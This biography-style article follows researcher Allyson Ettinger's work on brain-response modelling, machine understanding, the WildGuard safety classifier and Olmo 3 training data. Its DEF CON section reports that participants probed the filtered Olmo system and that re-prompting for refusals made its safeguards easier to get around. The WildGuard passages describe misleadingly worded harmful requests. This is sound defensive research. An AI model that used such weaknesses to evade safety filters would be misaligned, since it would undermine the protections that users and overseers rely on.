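In *Heuristic interpretation as rational inference*, Li and Ettinger (2023) returned to people and to the swapped waitress and customer. At "served", the sentence "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served" produces a larger P600 than the ordinary version does, but not a larger N400. The P600 is a positive brain response roughly 600 to 1,000 milliseconds after a word. Researchers had traditionally linked it to grammatical errors, but this sentence has none.

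According to several existing theories, readers briefly take such a sentence to mean something more likely, then notice that this meaning conflicts with the actual words. Li and Ettinger turned this idea into a calculation. It works as follows for the waitress sentence.

1. The model considers two interpretations: the literal one, and one with the nouns swapped back, "which customer the waitress had served".
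2. It scores each interpretation *m* of the sentence *s* by Bayes' rule, P(*m* | *s*) ∝ P(*m*) × P(*s* | *m*). The first factor is the plausibility of the interpretation, which Li and Ettinger estimated with GPT, OpenAI's language model from 2018. The second is lower the more letters one must change to turn the interpretation into the sentence.
3. It adopts the interpretation with the higher score. For this kind of sentence the gain in plausibility often outweighs the cost of the change, so the model swaps the nouns back.
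4. It computes the N400 from the probability of "served" in the adopted interpretation: N400 = −P(served | which customer the waitress had). This is what the ordinary sentence would give, so the N400 is no larger.
5. It computes the P600 from the distance between the two interpretations, as 1 − cos(V(adopted), V(literal)), where V turns a sentence into a vector. If the model had kept the literal interpretation, this would be zero. Here it is above zero, so the P600 is larger.

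The same calculation can explain why another experiment with swapped roles had the opposite result. People showed a larger N400 but no larger P600 for sentences like "which cowboy the bull had ridden". GPT assigned these sentences about the same probability as the ordinary ones, so the model usually left them unchanged, and "ridden" remained a poor fit. Ettinger's dissertation had reproduced this contrast in the N400, but mainly by comparing the verb with the last important word before it, a method that can't detect changes earlier in the sentence.

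GPT may have given the right result here partly by mistake. On a 100-point plausibility scale, people rated the cowboy sentences at 40 and the ordinary versions at 88, but GPT missed most of that difference. Li and Ettinger suggest that the brain's early sense of plausibility may also differ from people's considered ratings. The experiments they simulated don't test that possibility separately.

The model reproduced the presence or absence of both responses in eight of nine experiments. The exception was the experiment with "The dusty tabletops were devouring", in which people showed only a larger N400. The model also predicted a larger P600, because GPT rated "were devoured" as more likely, although devoured tabletops make no more sense. GPT had apparently learned that lifeless things are seldom the subjects of active verbs. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 also rated "were devoured" as more likely.

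A weakness of the model is that Li and Ettinger chose the alternative interpretations by hand. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024), which proposes a later model of both responses, criticizes such choices as subjective and hard to extend to other experiments. The measure of distance is also uncertain because it relies on sentence vectors from a version of DistilBERT. Li and Ettinger cite Yu's phrase study, which included DistilBERT among its five models, as a reason for caution.

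Other explanations don't involve a misreading. In Harm Brouwer's model, the N400 reflects the difficulty of retrieving a word's meaning, and the P600 reflects the difficulty of fitting it into the sentence. Aurnhammer (2023) also treats the P600 as a measure of this fitting effort in *The P600 as a continuous index of integration effort*. On this view, "served" is easy to retrieve after "waitress" and "customer" but hard to fit into the sentence, which would produce the same pattern. Li and Ettinger's success shows that a temporary misreading could explain the brain responses, but not that readers make one.

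### Ettinger on machine understanding

In 2022 Ettinger drew these studies together in a series of talks. She defined understanding as a human-level ability to extract, represent and use the information that language conveys. Experiments can test for this ability. The definition leaves aside whether a model needs contact with the real world to understand words, a question the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick discusses in Brain Inspired's *The Mind of a Language Model*.

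In *Tableau*, a University of Chicago magazine, Ettinger called recent progress "impressive and dramatic" and said it had led many people to conclude that machines might have reached humanlike understanding, but she was not convinced. The abstract of her May 2022 talk in Chicago, *"Understanding" and prediction*, reports that models were sensitive to words and to some distinctions of grammar and meaning, but showed "little sign of representing higher-level compositional meaning", or of using it reliably to predict words. In her November slides, she advised taking appearances of understanding with a "grain of salt". She also extended her suspicion about BERT and negation, suggesting that some of the models' wider limitations might be intrinsic to learning by word prediction.

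Composition mattered to her because people can't memorise every sentence, yet they understand new ones such as "three singing rabbits walked into the local bar". In her slides for a June 2022 panel, *Shades of meaning composition*, she noted that the usual definition, on which the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts, is too easy to satisfy. Even an average of word vectors meets it, though averaging ignores who did what to whom. She argued that a machine needs to arrive at the same meanings people do.

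The best case against her combines Lampinen's objection with her own research on people. Failing an unfamiliar test without instructions may show only that a model didn't recognise the task, and in the 2024 study a few examples could remove much of the failure. People also rely on shortcuts. In TWIML AI's *What the Human Brain Can Tell Us About NLP Models* (2021), Ettinger discussed the idea that pattern matching may not be exclusive to machines. If readers can briefly mistake who served whom and still count as understanding language, a model's use of shortcuts doesn't by itself prove that the model doesn't understand language.

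Ettinger answered that people don't rely on the shortcut alone. In her account of the P600, they also work out the sentence's literal meaning and reconcile it with the shortcut's result. She objected that the models seemed to have only the shortcut. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes her objection depend on whether a model can recover the literal meaning when given a fair chance, and a single prediction from a bare sentence is a poor test of that.

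Research from 2025 and 2026 supports a narrower version of her position. Work by Denning and colleagues suggests that large language models track who did what to whom but give it less weight than people do. In studies by Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues, a familiar topic or answer could still outweigh a "not", much as a penguin mentioned nearby could mislead the models in *COMPS*. These studies concern roles and negation, so they are only indirect evidence about phrases and inherited properties.

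Her broader statement in November 2022, that even basic aspects of meaning above the word level remained unsolved, no longer describes the best models. To get the perfect scores that Bao and colleagues recorded on their main logic puzzles, models had to work out exactly how "not" combined with the rest of each rule. Her suspicion about word prediction is harder to judge, because commercial models also receive other kinds of training. In the 2024 study, training to follow instructions made models more robust, as she might have expected, but the basic versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which had learned only by predicting words, also stayed above chance once they had seen a few examples.

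## Safety moderation and training data at the Allen Institute for AI

Ettinger most likely joined Ai2 in 2023. Her website gives neither a date nor a reason for the move, but her Chicago post ended around that year. *The Generative AI Paradox*, a paper she co-wrote that appeared in autumn 2023, lists only Ai2 and the University of Washington as its authors' institutions. She had already worked with some of her new colleagues. Her profile on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and papers, includes a May 2023 paper on the limits of transformers on compositional tasks, whose first author, Nouha Dziri, later worked with her on safety at Ai2.

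Paul Allen, the late co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in 2014 to advance AI research for the common good, according to GeekWire. Its main language models are called Olmo, originally short for Open Language Model. They are fully open, meaning Ai2 releases their training data, code and intermediate versions as well as their final weights. Many other developers of downloadable models release only the weights.

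### Producing and understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* took up a question from Ettinger's Chicago talks, whether fluent output is a sign of understanding. Its hypothesis was that models, unlike people, can produce good answers without a matching ability to understand them. Write g for a score at producing answers to a task *t*, and u for a score at understanding them. The hypothesis holds for the task if:

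g(human, t) = g(model, t) implies u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here ε is a reasonably large margin, so if a person and a model write equally good answers, the person should understand such answers considerably better.

The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they compared how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers with how well they picked the right answer from a list. They used 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading, summaries and common sense. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them, and on seven both models did. GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy changed little between the two cases.

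Second, they asked the models about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

The comparison with people is looser than the formula suggests, because the people who wrote the human answers were not the crowd workers who did the choosing, so no one was tested on both writing and understanding. In the second test, the team assumed that people could answer questions about their own writing. The paper also reports tests on images, but one program made the pictures and another judged them, so a mistake doesn't show that a model misunderstood its own work. It also cites studies in which models did find mistakes in their own answers. Still, the results show that in 2023 a model that could write a good answer could not always recognise one. The paper's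 first explanation was that training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. Ettinger had already voiced much the same suspicion about word prediction.

### WildGuard

Recognising a bad answer is the whole job in safety moderation, the automatic classification of users' requests and models' replies as harmful or harmless. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained a single model to answer three questions about an exchange:

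- Is the user's request harmful?
- Is the reply harmful?
- Did the model refuse the request?

Ettinger shared the second authorship with Liwei Jiang.

The third question is needed because a harmless reply can be either a useful answer or a needless refusal. A harmless reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal, but suppose a programmer asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. An explanation is harmless, and so is a reply that the model can't help with violence. Only a separate label for refusals can distinguish the two. Existing open tools were poor at detecting refusals, and the one trained to detect them did only slightly better than a list of keywords.

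WildGuard's training data consisted of 48,783 requests on their own and 37,976 requests with replies. They covered 13 kinds of risk, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Language models wrote most of the requests, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots and older datasets. The team included harmless requests that resembled harmful ones so the classifier could not rely on alarming words. They also collected both refusals and compliant replies to the same requests. This applies the reasoning behind minimal pairs to training data. A companion project, WildTeaming, supplied both harmful and harmless requests with misleading wording.

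GPT-4 labelled much of the data. When people checked 500 items, their majority label matched GPT-4's on 92 per cent of requests, 82 per cent of judgements about whether a reply was harmful, and 95 per cent of refusals.

For the test set, three people labelled each of 1,725 exchanges. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged items that deserved it) and recall R (the share of deserving items that the tool flagged):

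F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Question | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Best other open tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | 88.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |
| The same, for misleadingly worded requests only | 85.5 | 81.6 | 74.5 |
| Is the reply harmful? | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Did the model refuse? | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.1 |

WildGuard has about 7 billion parameters and anyone can download it, whereas GPT-4 was a paid service that OpenAI could change at any time. Both models were least accurate at judging whether a reply was harmful. The annotators agreed least on that question, so some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

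The team then used WildGuard as a filter for Tulu 2, a chat model, and replaced the model's response with a refusal whenever WildGuard detected harm. Tulu 2 alone complied with 79.8 per cent of 2,000 misleadingly worded harmful requests. With the filter, the system complied with 2.4 per cent of them and refused only one of 250 harmless requests. The next most effective filter let through 12.4 per cent of the harmful requests and refused 16 per cent of the harmless ones.

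These figures probably overstate WildGuard's performance, because the test requests came from WildTeaming, which had also supplied part of WildGuard's training data. On other groups' tests of harmful requests, WildGuard beat GPT-4 by an average of 1.5 points. It still beat every other open tool by about six points.

### A public search for flaws

In August 2024, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried to find flaws in an Olmo model that used WildGuard as its filter. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the event and its lessons in *To Err is AI*. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. A panel from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

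The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. Any language model will sometimes fail, so participants had to show that this one failed systematically. Many were used to computer security, where a single successful break-in proves a flaw, so they submitted single prompts. On the first day the panel began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a wider failure. By that evening it had received so many $50 attempts to trick the filter that it stopped paying for them. One security engineer, at first frustrated by the rules, eventually earned $2,350. The authors believe he would have given up without the small prizes.

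Another participant, who had a background in policy research, studied the model card, the document that describes what a model is for. According to the card, the model could handle all common uses. The participant showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and Ai2 changed the card to exclude legal advice.

The panel found that when the WildGuard filter detected harm, the event's software prompted Olmo to answer again with instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made the safeguards easier to get around. The 2.4 per cent in the earlier experiment depended on inserting a refusal, so it would not have applied to this system. McGregor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers document the safety of the whole system, not just of its models.

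They also recommend that developers state what a model is for, reward evidence of systematic failure, and prohibit uses for which they have no experts to judge complaints. They propose recording flaws in a public database, as is done for software vulnerabilities. Their main proposal for policymakers is a "safe harbor" that would legally protect independent testers even when a developer has no reporting programme. Ettinger has made no known public statement of her own on AI risk or regulation, and this joint proposal is the closest she has come to making one.

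### Choosing data for Olmo 3

On her website, Ettinger now describes safety moderation as earlier work and training data as her speciality, particularly for midtraining. Midtraining is a short stage of training on selected high-quality data, between general pretraining and later tuning for instructions and reasoning. The site's news items include the releases of OLMo 2 in November 2024, FlexOlmo in July 2025 and Olmo 3 in November 2025. FlexOlmo lets organisations contribute to a shared model without pooling their data.

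*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger's name comes first only because the 30 core contributors are listed alphabetically by first name. The paper's statement of contributions lists her, with 13 others, under "data curation infrastructure and experimentation" and, with 26 others, under "mid- and post-training data curation and experimentation". It does not divide the work further, so the midtraining results can be credited only to a group that included her.

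Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and midtraining used 100 billion. The team had about 2.2 trillion tokens of candidate data for those 100 billion places. Trying every combination in full would have cost far too much, so they first tested individual datasets with microanneals, which are small, cheap training runs. The name comes from annealing, the practice of finishing a training run with smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. A standard microanneal works as follows:

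1. Choose a candidate dataset and take 5 billion tokens from it.
2. Add 5 billion tokens of web text.
3. Continue training a partly trained model on the 10 billion tokens.
4. Train another copy of the same model on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.
5. Compare the two on a range of tests.

The gain from a dataset is therefore:

gain = score(5 billion candidate + 5 billion web) − score(10 billion web)

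The web-only run is the control. Any extra training might improve a model, and the subtraction removes that part of the improvement.

For one candidate, Reddit-to-Flashcards, the team chose Reddit discussion groups on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini turn their posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. The microanneal gave these scores.

| Test | Web text only | With flashcards | Gain |
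|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, many subjects) | 55.6 | 58.8 | +3.2 |
| ARC (multiple choice, science) | 78.1 | 80.7 | +2.6 |
| GenQA (questions without options) | 53.4 | 52.5 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4 | 21.2 | −1.2 |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | 6.1 | 4.5 | −1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 16.0 | 14.5 | −1.5 |

The gains are on multiple-choice tests, which have the same format as the flashcards, and the score for open questions fell slightly. The model may therefore have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without learning many new facts. The smaller differences may also be noise. The team kept the dataset, which contributes 5.9 billion tokens to the final mix.

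The mathematics microanneals did not have this control. The team assessed 25 sources in 80 runs and compared each result with the model's score before the run. One dataset raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points, but that figure includes any gain from further training in general. It is useful for ranking mathematics datasets against one another, but cannot be compared with the 3.2 points for the flashcards.

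The team also used microanneals to test formatting, changing one thing at a time, as Ettinger had in her tests of BERT. Chat data usually contains special markers that show where each person's turn begins and ends. The team trained on the same instruction data with and without them. Adding the markers lowered the GSM8K score from 49.4 per cent to zero. Replacing them with ordinary text in the same layout gave a score of 46.0 per cent, so the layout was not the cause. The model had begun to print the markers in its answers, and the score fell mostly because the scoring program could not read those answers. The team removed the markers from the midtraining data.

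### Testing the full mix

A dataset that helps on its own may add little to a mix that already contains something similar. The team therefore combined the promising datasets into full 100-billion-token mixes and trained a model on each. They then gave each model some instruction training to check that the gains would last. The team ran five rounds, and the paper reports three of them.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
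|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.4 | 48.7 | 57.1 |
| Code | 23.4 | 24.4 | 27.7 |
| Filling gaps in code | 28.4 | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| Open questions | 68.3 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Average of all tests | 49.7 | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Average after instruction training | 35.2 | 35.3 | 37.3 |

Every measure improved from the first round to the last, with most of the progress in mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but performance at filling gaps in code fell between rounds 3 and 5.

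The fifth round was also the first after the team had removed documents that overlapped with the tests, so its gains are probably understated. Some collections had contained whole test sets. Removing the overlap lowered the scores on several tests, which is expected if the model had been memorising answers. But the model did better on GSM8K, which had leaked completely, after the removal, probably because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

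The team compared its final mix with two deliberately lopsided ones. A mix heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning scored 60.8 in mathematics, against 57.3 for the final mix, but only 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology, against 77.4. A mix without mathematics, code or reasoning scored 27.5 in mathematics and gained almost nothing elsewhere. The team had to judge how much each ability mattered, and settled on roughly one-third web pages and PDFs, one-fifth code and one-fifth mathematics, and the rest question-and-answer data, worked reasoning and instructions.

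According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the larger reasoning model was the strongest fully open one of its kind when it was released on 20 November 2025. It performed nearly as well as Qwen 3 32B, a leading Chinese model of the same size, after training on about one-sixth as many tokens. An updated version followed in December. Midtraining was one of several training stages, so the final scores don't measure its contribution. Olmo 3 also used 49,373 prompts from the WildGuard data, part of Ettinger's safety work, in the first stage of instruction training for the chat version.

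### Position in 2026

In March 2026, Ettinger's website listed her as a Senior Research Scientist at Ai2, working with the Olmo pretraining team. That month Ai2 announced the departure of its chief executive, Ali Farhadi. Later that spring, according to GeekWire, at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including much of the core of the Olmo project. Among them were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski, who had all worked on data curation for Olmo 3. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, had said in March that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The institute's main funder had also switched from a general annual budget to funding specific proposals.

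GeekWire does not name Ettinger among those who left, but its list may be incomplete. The latest direct evidence of her affiliation is her Hugging Face profile, which still listed Ai2 as her organisation in June 2026, though such profiles can be out of date. Ai2 has continued to build open models, and on 30 November 2026 it announced a week of fully open releases, beginning with Olmicro. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes Olmicro as five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for researchers with modest computing resources.
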